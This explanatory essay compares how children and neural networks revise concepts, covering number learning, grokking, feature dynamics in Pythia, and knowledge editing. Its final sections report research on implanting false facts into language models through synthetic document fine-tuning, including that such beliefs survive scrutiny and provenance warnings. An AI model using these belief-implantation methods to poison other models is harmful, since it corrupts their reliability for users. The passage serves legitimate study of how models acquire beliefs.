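With ten number words and α at 0.75, the word a learner hears has a probability of 0.775 if its hypothesis gives that word, 0.1 if it gives no word and 0.025 if it gives a different one. A simulated one-knower therefore does better to leave "five" undefined than to guess.

These numbers also explain why the leap is sudden. In the main simulations, the recursion penalty makes the counting program about 72 billion times less probable at the start. But each time the learner hears the right word for a set of four or more, the counting program gives that word 7.75 times the probability that a three-knower's program does. Ignoring mislabelled sets and differences in length, twelve such examples favour counting by about 47 billion to one, which isn't quite enough to overcome the penalty. The thirteenth makes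 counting the more probable program, and the learner acquires all the remaining words together. Adults seldom use the larger number words with small children, so it takes a while for a child to hear thirteen examples.

Piantadosi and colleagues gave the model number words in roughly the proportions in which children aged 20 to 40 months hear them. It learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then how to count. It roughly followed this order across a very wide range of penalties. But with no extra penalty it learned to count soon after "one", and with an extreme penalty it spent a long time knowing only the first four number words. The researchers chose the penalty, so the model explains why there are stages and then a leap to counting, but doesn't predict when the leap happens.

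The researchers also tested the model on a number system that restarts after five, so that a set of six is "one" and a set of seven is "two". The model can express this system by adding a condition to the counting program, which returns "one" if removing one object leaves a set called "five". The condition makes the program longer and gives the wrong English words for larger sets, so a model trained on ordinary English gives it a very low probability. When the researchers labelled the sets according to the restarting system, the model learned that system instead, which shows that it could learn systems other than the ordinary numbers.

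However, Jan's problem is slightly different. Jan's list of words itself loops, while in the simulation only the way of applying the list to sets does. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes the list for granted, and suggest that a similar preference for simplicity would help in learning it too. After fifty new words in a row, it would be surprising if the next were an old one. That is sensible, but children also learn the days of the week, which do loop, so they must find out from other people which lists continue without repeating.

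### Whether this is bootstrapping

Carey doesn't accept that the model bootstraps. Its simulated learner doesn't need the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" to discover counting, and could in principle learn to count first. In her account, those meanings are half of the analogy. She also doesn't believe that a child searches as the model does. The model kept about 11,000 programs for comparison, even though its designers had chosen 15 relevant operations in advance. A real child has many other concepts, and a search that included them all would become unmanageable. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, also doubt that the model performs Quinian bootstrapping, although they accept that it reorganises its procedures roughly as children do.

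Piantadosi and colleagues agree that their version differs from Carey's. Their learner changes its program because it hears larger number words that the old program can't explain, and a learner that heard only "one", "two" and "three" would never learn to count. They also predict, as Carey's account does, that a child who recited the number words in alphabetical order, starting with "eight, five, four", wouldn't make the leap to counting, because the next word would no longer go with one more object.

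Some of Carey's evidence that a learner can grasp larger number words without being shown examples comes from Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for more than 30 years. Alex had learned to label sets of three and four, then two and five, and finally one and six. He had never learned to count or to recite the number words in order. Pepperberg then taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, and taught him that 7 is bigger than 6 and smaller than 8. Nobody had shown him a set of seven or eight with its name.

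The first time someone asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he gave the right word. With eight, he first said "seven" and then corrected himself. When he had to pick out the colour of the blocks that numbered seven or eight, he was right on 11 of 12 trials. What he had learned was equally consistent with 7 meaning twenty, so he must have assumed that the next numeral meant one more.

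The 2012 model couldn't have learned this way, because it requires number words paired with sets, and Alex had no count list. Still, Alex was a single bird with decades of unusual training, and Carey doesn't know how finely he could judge quantities without words. If he could already tell seven objects from six, he may have learned a name for something he could already represent, which wouldn't be the kind of new concept that Fodor denied learning could create.

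### Inventing a new type of representation

Das and colleagues try to keep the precision of the 2012 model while restoring Carey's analogy. They model a child's knowledge as a set of types. In programming, a type is a kind of data together with the operations that work on it. Text, for example, is a type that a program can join or search. In the model, a type consists of the states a child can use to represent the world and the operations that relate those states.

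A young child has one type for small sets of tracked objects and another for approximate quantities, each with ways to compare and add. She also knows the number words, but they don't yet form a complete type because she can only use them to say which word comes next.

By the time the child is a three-knower, she knows two cases in which moving to the next number word adds one object, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three". A two-knower knows only the first case, which could be an accident. Once the child sees the pattern, she can store her knowledge more compactly. Instead of remembering three unrelated meanings, she remembers the list of number words, the meaning of "one", and a rule that each further word adds one object.

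The rule soon stops working, because the child can't picture a set of five as five separate objects. The model then creates a new type whose states are the number words themselves. This type represents five as "one more than four". It has its own addition, which takes two number words and gives another, so the child can reason about exact numbers without imagining objects.

The model chooses among whole systems of knowledge by how useful each one is:

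usefulness = (weight × accuracy) − memory cost − computation cost − a constant

The two costs are weighted, and the weight on accuracy grows with time, so the simulated child becomes more willing to accept a high-cost system that gives right answers. A separate discovery cost measures how hard it is to reach a new system from the current one. The probability that the child considers a system falls exponentially as this cost rises. Because the discovery cost is separate, counting can be hard to discover but easy to remember.

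The separate penalty for computation helps explain why some children can count out six fish but can't say whether six is more than nine. In the model, such a child compares two numbers by counting up to each from one, which takes so long that she gives up and guesses. Later she remembers that number words further along the list mean larger numbers, and later still that each word means exactly one more than the last. The 2012 model has only a program for naming the size of a set, so it doesn't represent these other abilities.

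The model also fits differences between languages. Slovenian has a special grammatical form for two things, and Slovenian children learn "two" earlier than English-speaking children, but this doesn't lead them to make the leap to counting any sooner. Das and colleagues reproduce the direction of these effects, but don't try to match their size, by adding the grammatical forms to the simulated child's knowledge and adjusting how much counting practice the child gets.

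They extended the approach to fractions, with 110 candidate systems. Children often treat a fraction as two whole numbers, so they calculate that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖. In the model, simulated learners correct this error after they connect the written fraction with a physical quantity that they can divide. Smith, Solomon and Carey found the same connection between children's ideas of number and matter.

### The evidence from counting practice

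The two models differ on whether extra practice with small numbers helps a three-knower grasp counting sooner. The 2012 model implies that it won't, because she can already explain every use of "one", "two" and "three". The newer model implies that it should, because the practice draws her attention to the match between the words and the sets. According to Das and colleagues, a 2020 training study by Dominic Gibson and others found that extra counting with small numbers did help children grasp counting sooner.

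This counts against the 2012 model as it stands, though perhaps not against the whole approach. The model assumes that every child can move along the count list perfectly from the start. If real children can't do this reliably, practice with small numbers could help by improving their reciting and pointing, without their drawing any analogy. A study that improved children's counting routine but hid the match between number words and sets would help distinguish these explanations.

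Das and colleagues also argue that their model explains why the leap never comes before a child knows "three", whereas in the 2012 model a smaller penalty on recursion would make it come earlier. This is an advantage, but they too made some choices by hand. They set counting to become easier to discover the longer the simulated child has been a three-knower, so the model doesn't explain how she comes to notice the pattern.

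### Whether either model answers Fodor

The 2012 model learns only by testing combinations of operations it already has, so it doesn't refute Fodor's first two steps. Piantadosi and colleagues dispute the third. They argue that if thinking is a kind of computation, a rich enough programming language can express any concept, even one with no obvious parts, such as bureaucrat. A child could then learn such a concept by finding the right program. On this view, new concepts come from combining existing operations in new ways, and the underlying language never changes.

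Piantadosi and colleagues' model can combine its parts into a counting program only because it starts with recursion. They point out that recursion isn't a concept of number, since it only runs the current program again on some set, and most recursive programs don't count. That is a good answer to the charge that they built in the whole numbers. But it doesn't show that learning can increase what a mind can express, since the model could have expressed the counting program from the beginning.

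Das and colleagues say that their model avoids this. They distinguish the child's early systems for quantity, which she can use at once, from a general ability to define new types, which she can use only when something like the count list prompts it. But the child still has that ability before she can use it. And in practice the model finds the new type by searching 75 candidate systems that the researchers specified in advance, including the counting system.

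Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that no model could avoid this, and that it matters less than it seems. She compares a learner to a typewriter with unlimited paper. An English typewriter can produce *The Tempest*, but not a poem in Russian or a painting by Vermeer. Everything it could type is its latent hypothesis space, and the pages already typed are its explicit hypothesis space. Just as a person can read, edit or burn only the typed pages, a learner can test and reason with only the hypotheses she has formed.

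Any theory of how learning adds to the latent space would have to describe a process or set of rules, and whatever those rules could produce would form a larger latent space that was there from the start. The only alternative is that new hypotheses appear at random, with no explanation. Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial". Every concept is innate in the sense that the brain must be able to represent it, but that doesn't mean a child can already think with it.

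She also rejects the inference from "we can't define dog" to "dog is innate". Learners can build hypotheses from parts at a lower level than the concepts they can think about, just as a typist produces a play by pressing keys and not by combining other plays. If so, there is no reason to expect that people can say what their concepts consist of.

Perfors and Carey agree more than their different terms suggest. Rey says that a child already possesses all her future concepts, in a sense close to Perfors's latent space. Perfors and Carey both think that possessing concepts in this sense leaves every question about learning open. They disagree about how a concept becomes available. Perfors describes a search among the concepts a learner could construct, whereas Carey thinks "hypothesis space" is a misleading name for the range of things an indigo bunting or a child learning to count could end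 up learning.

If every learner has a latent space, it is more useful to ask how large that space is and how strongly the learner's prior favours the right answer. By these measures, the model by Das and colleagues builds in more than the 2012 model, because it chooses among 75 ready-made systems while the 2012 model has to construct its own. The theory of learning behind the Das model is nonetheless closer to Carey's.

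Neural networks also have latent spaces. Perfors points out that a network's architecture and learning rule determine which functions it can learn, even though no one lists them. Researchers can't show that training took a network beyond that space, but they can observe whether the network starts using a distinction it didn't use before.

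## How concepts reorganise while a neural network is trained

A neural network learns a new distinction through many tiny changes to its weights. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Unlike a step in the program-learning models, no single step adds a law or splits a symbol. Even so, the way a network groups things can stay the same for a long time and then change quickly.

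### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) used a small network devised by David Rumelhart to explain children's conceptual development. The network receives an item and a type of question, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to give the item's properties, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". Its training doesn't specify which items are alike. At first, its activations are about the same for all the items. Then the activations for plants separate from those for animals, later those for birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally those for individual items from each other. McClelland became interested in the network because the psychologist Frank Keil had observed a similar order in children.

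Rogers and McClelland offered this as an alternative to the view that children have intuitive theories. They objected that nobody who held that view had described a mechanism or explained how memory stores and uses a theory. Symbolic modellers objected in turn that no network had discovered concepts and laws together. Rogers and McClelland's book also includes simulations of coalescence, in which separate concepts merge, so their claims are not limited to concepts that split.

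A simulation can show that differentiation happens without explaining why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained it by studying a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network only multiplies and adds. One set of weights turns an item into a list of activations, and a second set turns those into predicted properties. A single set could compute anything these two can, but the two learn differently because the change to each depends on the current size of the other. While both are close to zero, they hardly change. As each grows, it speeds up the other, until the error is almost gone and both stop changing.

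The network learns the table of items and properties as several separate patterns, called modes. Each mode links a way of dividing the items to the properties that go with it, so one might link the division between animals and plants to moving and having roots. A mode's strength, s, is greater when the division accounts for more of the table. If a is how much of the mode the network has learned, then after t passes through the data:

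a(t) = s × E ÷ (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = e^(2st/τ)

Here a₀ is the small starting value of a, and τ is larger when training changes the weights more slowly. The equation gives an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. The network has almost finished learning the mode after about (τ/s) × ln(s/a₀) passes, so it learns strong modes first.

For example, a network could be trained on a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In this example, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The mode for what all four share has a strength of √7 (about 2.65), the mode that separates animals from plants has a strength of √3 (about 1.73), and the mode that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of 1. If τ is 100 and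 a₀ is 0.01, the network almost finishes learning these modes after about 211, 298 and 461 passes, respectively. The table gives the percentage of each mode learned along the way, and how strongly the network predicts that a salmon can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Passes | What all four share | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | "A salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 16% | 7% | 0.11 |
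| 150 | 91% | 51% | 17% | 0.27 |
| 200 | 99% | 86% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 300 | 100% | 99% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 450 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The last column rises and then falls, although every pass included the fact that salmon don't fly. A quarter of the items fly, so a network that treats all items alike moves towards predicting 0.25 for each of them. Half of the animals fly, so the prediction for the salmon rises further as the network separates animals from plants. It falls only when the network separates the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who say that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from seeing worms.

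A network with a single set of weights never makes this kind of mistake, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the right answer. It learns all the modes at about the same time, along curves that are steepest at the start. The stages therefore come from having two layers, and the data determine their order.

The theory also deals with a chicken-and-egg problem like the one in the magnetism model. To know which items belong to a category, a learner needs to know which properties matter, and the reverse. The network learns both together, provided that the category is coherent enough. Saxe and colleagues define coherence as:

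C = [(p − q)² ÷ (q(1 − q))] × (items in the category × its properties) ÷ √(all items × all properties)

Here p is how often the category's properties occur in its members, and q is how often properties occur otherwise. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a C of about 1.26 when the part in square brackets equals 1, so the network can learn it.

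In this account, concepts change through repeated exposure to the same data. Each salmon conflicted with the network's coarse grouping from the first pass, but the network needed hundreds of passes to respond. The differentiation is modest, more like learning to tell collies from poodles than like separating weight from density, because learning to tell a canary from a salmon leaves the division between animals and plants unchanged. In the equation, learning one mode never alters another, so the mathematics explains when new distinctions appear but not how an old one could lose its role.

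### From memorised answers to a general method

A network can also replace one way of solving a problem with another. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic problems and held some back as a test. The networks soon got all the training problems right but did no better than chance on the test. After much more training on the same problems, their test scores rose sharply. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

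Neel Nanda and his colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to do modular addition. In modular addition, counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock, so nine plus five is two on a 12-hour clock. One way to get this answer is to turn the hand 270° for the nine and another 150° for the five. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° points to two. The network had learned a similar method, representing each number as a rotation and combining the rotations with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

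The network used rotations at only a few speeds, or frequencies, which gave the researchers two ways to measure its progress. They could remove everything except those frequencies to see how well the general method worked alone, or remove only those frequencies to see how much the network still relied on memorised answers. Both measurements changed gradually before the test score jumped. The general method had formed while the test score was still poor, but the memorised answers interfered with it. The score jumped in the final phase, as training removed the memorised answers.

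Training removed them because of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. Barez and colleagues describe later work by Vikrant Varma and others, who explained grokking as a competition between the two solutions. Memorising needs more weight for each additional answer, but a general method needs about the same weight however many problems it solves, so with enough training data the general method needs less. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorising if they continued training it on too few problems. They found this "ungrokking", and also cases where the two solutions were closely matched and the network only partly generalised.

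Other researchers have also corrected the early picture. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from modular addition to other mathematical operations, for which rotations on a circle are not enough. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers soon found grokking in networks simpler than transformers, though some people had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

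Grokking is clearly more than belief revision, since the network ends up using relations among all the numbers instead of a list of separate answers. But unlike a child or scientist who gives up a theory because of an anomaly, the network had no evidence against its old solution. The memorised answers were all correct, and the network was never trained on the problems that memorisation failed on. It changed because training penalised the old solution more than the new one, which is similar to the preference for short theories in the program-learning models.

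### Following features through a language model's training

Nobody knows in advance what method a language model will learn, so researchers must look for its concepts without a formula. They use saved copies of the model from different stages of training, called checkpoints, and break its activations down into features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that is active on only a small part of the text and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

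In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family of open models designed for such research. They learned one set of features for all the checkpoints together, instead of finding features separately at each checkpoint and trying to match them. Each feature has its own vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and comparing its direction across checkpoints shows whether the feature has rotated.

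Some features exist before any training, because even random weights respond more to some inputs than to others. These features weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then gradually fade. Most of the rest begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these last for over 60% of the checkpoints. Also around step 1,000, the directions of most features turn by almost 90 degrees, and after that they rotate slowly.

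Before step 1,000, the model mainly learns how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature phase. In the second phase, simpler features tend to appear first. Features that respond to the previous word appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that help continue a sequence seen earlier in the text appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When another language model rated 100 features for complexity, the more complex ones peaked later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

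They also checked that the smaller model used these features. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" and not "is", a model has to connect the verb with "teachers". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" appeared later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only those features recovered it.

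A feature can rotate without changing its meaning, so the great rotation at step 1,000 need not be a conceptual revolution. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features in two small Pythia models by the text they respond to. They found about 50 in each model that lasted through most of training. By step 1,000, the text these features responded to was largely settled, but their directions had hardly begun to settle. Features also appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

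Stecher and colleagues call the lasting features a scaffold that supports the rest of the model's concepts. In the smaller model, removing all 51 lasting features increased the prediction error by 0.90 nats (a unit of information). Removing 49 equally broad but less lasting features increased it by 0.57, and removing 52 narrow ones made no clear difference. But the uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap, and in the larger model the narrow features mattered more than the broad, less lasting ones. Much of the damage also came from removing features that track how the text divides into bytes, so the scaffold is less like a set of basic concepts than its name suggests.

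Two other studies found changes that look more like coalescence. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features for particular words give way to features for whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and that this continues after the model's accuracy has stopped improving. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) likewise reports that some features for single words shift or group into features for broader concepts. A model that once had a detector for each word and now treats many words alike has changed how its concepts are related. But adding a general category to particular ones is an ordinary part of learning. To show coalescence in Carey's sense, researchers would have to find that the model had earlier treated the members of the new category as different sorts of thing, and that it then drew new conclusions about them.

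The method used to find features is another reason for caution, because its results can vary from run to run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied a standard method several times to the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of the units the model actually uses. A feature that seems to split or vanish during training may therefore do so in the features from one run but not in those from another.

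### When behaviour changes later than the concept

Even a well-chosen test of behaviour can give the wrong date for a change, because training also has to develop the model's readout. In a language model, these are the weights that turn the final activations into a score for each possible next word. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took the activations of a Pythia model at step 1,000 for the words "The keys to the cabinet". The readout from that step gave "is" a higher score than "are", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same activations reversed the order.

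Probes confirmed that the activations already encoded that the subject was plural. He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between what the activations encoded and what the model answered sooner, with little effect on final performance. So a sudden improvement early in training may mean that a model has begun to express a distinction it could already represent. Similarly, children may have a concept before they can show it in a particular task.

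### Changing the data to change the method

To find out whether conflicting evidence drives a change, researchers need to control the evidence. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained small language models on ordinary text plus varying amounts of artificial text made up of sentences that correctly compared two countries. At each checkpoint, they worked out which of three rules best predicted the model's answers.

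At first, the models tended to choose the country they had seen mentioned more often. This rule is reasonable, since larger countries tend to get more mentions, but it gives the wrong answer for France and Brazil. Next, they tended to choose whichever country came first in the question, or whichever came last. Some of them began to choose the larger country only after that.

Whether the models learned to compare areas depended on how much of the training text consisted of comparisons. At 0.01% or less, they never did and kept choosing by position. At 0.1%, they started to answer correctly after about 2,500 steps. At 1%, they did so within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the position rule. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the first rule became much weaker. The rules appeared in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters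 (weights), trained on ordinary text, although not every model went through every phase on every task.

This is the clearest case so far of conflicting evidence leading to a new method. Every sentence in which the less famous country was larger counted against the first rule, and a model needed enough such sentences to learn a better one. The comparisons were in the training mixture from the start, rather than introduced after the model had settled on a rule. Training a finished model on facts that contradict earlier ones is a separate kind of experiment. The first rule also persisted, since late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

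The artificial sentences also had the same wording as the test questions, so a model could learn to answer the questions without a concept of area that it could use for anything else, such as working out how long it would take to cross a country.

### Adding a missing concept

A learner may have plenty of evidence but lack a concept that would make sense of it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who thinks the earth is flat and tracks her distance from each pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole takes her away from the other. If she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both, which she can't explain without a concept of depth.

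Parisini and colleagues test whether three concepts, two that a model has and a third that it lacks, are "frustrated". Suppose the two known concepts oppose each other. If the third is positively related to both, the three are frustrated, because a concept positively related to the first should oppose the second. In general, frustration occurs when the sign of the relation between the known concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relations to the third. Parisini and colleagues measure these relations by how the concepts affect the answer to a particular task, since the ordinary angles between the concepts' directions did not reveal frustration.

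For one task, they trained a model to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, basing its answer only on two concepts, positive and negative sentiment. These opposed each other, but a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment, was associated with both. When they trained another model with all three, the first two were less frustrated, so including intensity had reorganised how the model represented them. They found the same when they added wing pattern to a model that distinguished gulls from terns by shape and the colour of their upper parts.

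This fits the idea that a concept's place depends on the concepts around it. However, Parisini and colleagues trained two models separately, so neither revised its concepts. The researchers also chose the missing concept and supplied the examples of it, which is the part of discovery that Fodor thought learning couldn't explain. The effect was only just statistically significant in each task (p = 0.0488).

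"Contradiction" is also too strong a word for frustration. Intense headlines can be both more positive and more negative than average, even if positive headlines are seldom negative. All three relations can hold at once, unlike the beliefs in Carey's rice puzzle. In simulations, frustration made models less accurate when they were limited to the known concepts and lacked the third. But the models had no mechanism for detecting the problem and adding a concept to solve it.

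### Whether the result is a theory

An intuitive theory should help a learner with questions she wasn't taught to answer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in a network that predicts the orbits of planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also apply to many things that aren't planets. The researchers wanted to know whether what the network had learned was more like Kepler's description or Newton's explanation.

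Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. This should have been easy if the network already used something like Newton's laws, but its force predictions were poor.

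In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

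Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. The researchers then assigned an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, to each board position and trained the networks on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represented the board should give those sequences the same label. One of the networks, a transformer, did so about 70% of the time, no more often than a transformer that hadn't been trained on Othello. It was also worse than the untrained one at giving different boards different labels. It tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, a concept that is useful for predicting moves but for little else.

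Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

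The networks still didn't learn Newton's account if they were given a long stretch of the orbit. When a network had 100 past positions as input, a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers gave a network only two positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws but not to fit an ellipse to the path.

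This is a good explanation of why the first network had no accurate map of space, but it is weaker evidence that a network can learn Newton's theory. All the planets in the new experiment orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not retest whether a network could apply the same law to new problems. They chose a limit of two positions because they already knew what Newton's laws require.

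The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the one given only two. None of its training data conflicted with the idea that planets move in ellipses, and it had no other task, such as predicting a cannonball's path, that required a concept of force.

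## How further training revises what a language model has learned

Researchers can study how a language model responds to conflicting evidence by training it further on text that contradicts what it has learned. They usually choose a single fact, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, and train the model to give a different temperature. The model can state the new temperature in concepts it already has, so this is at most belief revision. Because beliefs are connected, researchers can check whether related ones change too. Some have also tried to change what a model has learned about a law of physics, or to make it divide a category.

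### Three ways to change a fact

The most direct way to revise a fact that a language model has learned is to edit its weights. For example, an editing method can change a small part of the network so that the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The method treats one set of weights, W, as a lookup table. The key, k, is the activations at the last token of "France", and the weights return the value W × k, which helps to produce "Paris". The method looks for a change to the weights, D, such that (W + D) × k gives the value for "Rome". AlphaEdit, a newer method, also requires D × k′ to be zero for the keys k′ of many other facts, so that their values stay the same.

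Another way is to fine-tune the model on a short statement of the fact, repeated many times. This teaches the model to produce the sentence, but not necessarily to use the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this on open Qwen3 models with invented facts, most of which conflict with general knowledge. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the models questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

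Each answer received two marks. The strict mark required the right conclusion, while the lenient mark also accepted an answer that stated the fact without drawing the conclusion. After training on one repeated statement, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient mark than on the strict one. After training on 24 varied examples of the same fact, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

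Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long did not consistently improve performance on questions that required reasoning. The varied examples included some consequences of the fact, so the models could have memorized those. But 24 examples that only asked for the fact or reworded it also reduced the gap, from 27.4 points to 5.4. Training on different wordings of a fact apparently helps a model reason with it. Zorvathine is a new concept for the model, though an easy one in Carey's sense, since the model already has the concept of a metal.

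A more thorough method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, is to fine-tune the model on thousands of documents from an imaginary world in which the new fact is true. Another language model writes the documents in the style of news articles, textbooks, academic papers and so on. It works from a description of several paragraphs that gives the fact, the supposed evidence for it and some of its consequences.

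### How far a false fact spreads

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared these documents with AlphaEdit and with a prompt that asserted the fact. They measured "belief depth", which is how closely a fact inserted by researchers behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They used 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility and, in most experiments, inserted them one at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

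| Grade | Example of a false fact | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
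| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then measured generality, robustness and how closely the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for real knowledge.

In the generality tests, the models were never asked about the fact directly. If the false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The models trained on documents generally used the false facts in all three kinds of test, though much less reliably when the fact was egregious and the test was a practical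 task. The edited models mostly failed to use them.

One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether a master's course in finance should spend its limited time on psychology or on quantitative methods. The model trained on documents recommended psychology and cited the invented research on Fibonacci ratios, while the edited model discussed both options without mentioning that research. Training a model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

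The variety of the documents matters, as it did for Zorvathine. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from a wider range of prompts, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but scores for generality rose substantially. The false facts also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

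These facts do extend to cases that nobody taught, but this may be less impressive than it seems, because the documents include many consequences of each fact. A model that has read 40,000 documents may sometimes recall a consequence instead of working it out. The comparison also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because such methods are designed for single associations, such as the one between France and Paris. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into one-sentence claims. Short claims lacked the context that would link them, and in long claims the key contained information about the whole sentence, not just its subject. Giving the method several versions of every claim did not reliably help.

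### Gravity, plausibility and scrutiny

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact, and had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. The models trained on documents kept most of their false facts, while the edited models did not. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 32B, having the model reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. The model switched between the false fact and the true one partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

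The main exceptions were the egregious facts. After training on documents about inverse-cube gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a passage that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Models also rarely chose the false version of an egregious fact when they could compare full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

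The false inverse-cube law of gravity needs no new concepts, because "force", "mass" and "distance" can mean the same as they do in the real inverse-square law. If two bodies move twice as far apart, the force between them falls to an eighth under the false law instead of a quarter. The false law is difficult to adopt because so much else depends on the real one. For example, planets could not keep to stable orbits under an inverse-cube attraction, so a learner who really adopted it would have to change many other beliefs or find a way to explain them.

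The model seems to have ended up with two laws of gravity, each of which it uses for a different kind of question, much as diSessa describes physics students doing. On that evidence, the training added a competing belief without removing the old one, and didn't give the model a new theory of gravity.

A false fact was easier to implant if the model already considered it fairly probable. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well the facts were implanted. Less plausible facts also needed more training documents. In these respects, the training worked rather like Bayes' rule, with the model's original probabilities as the prior.

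A sensible Bayesian learner would also consider where the evidence came from, but the model largely did not. In one experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked about them. It also made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing. A person can reject an observation that looks suspicious, but this kind of training seems to give a model little opportunity to do so.

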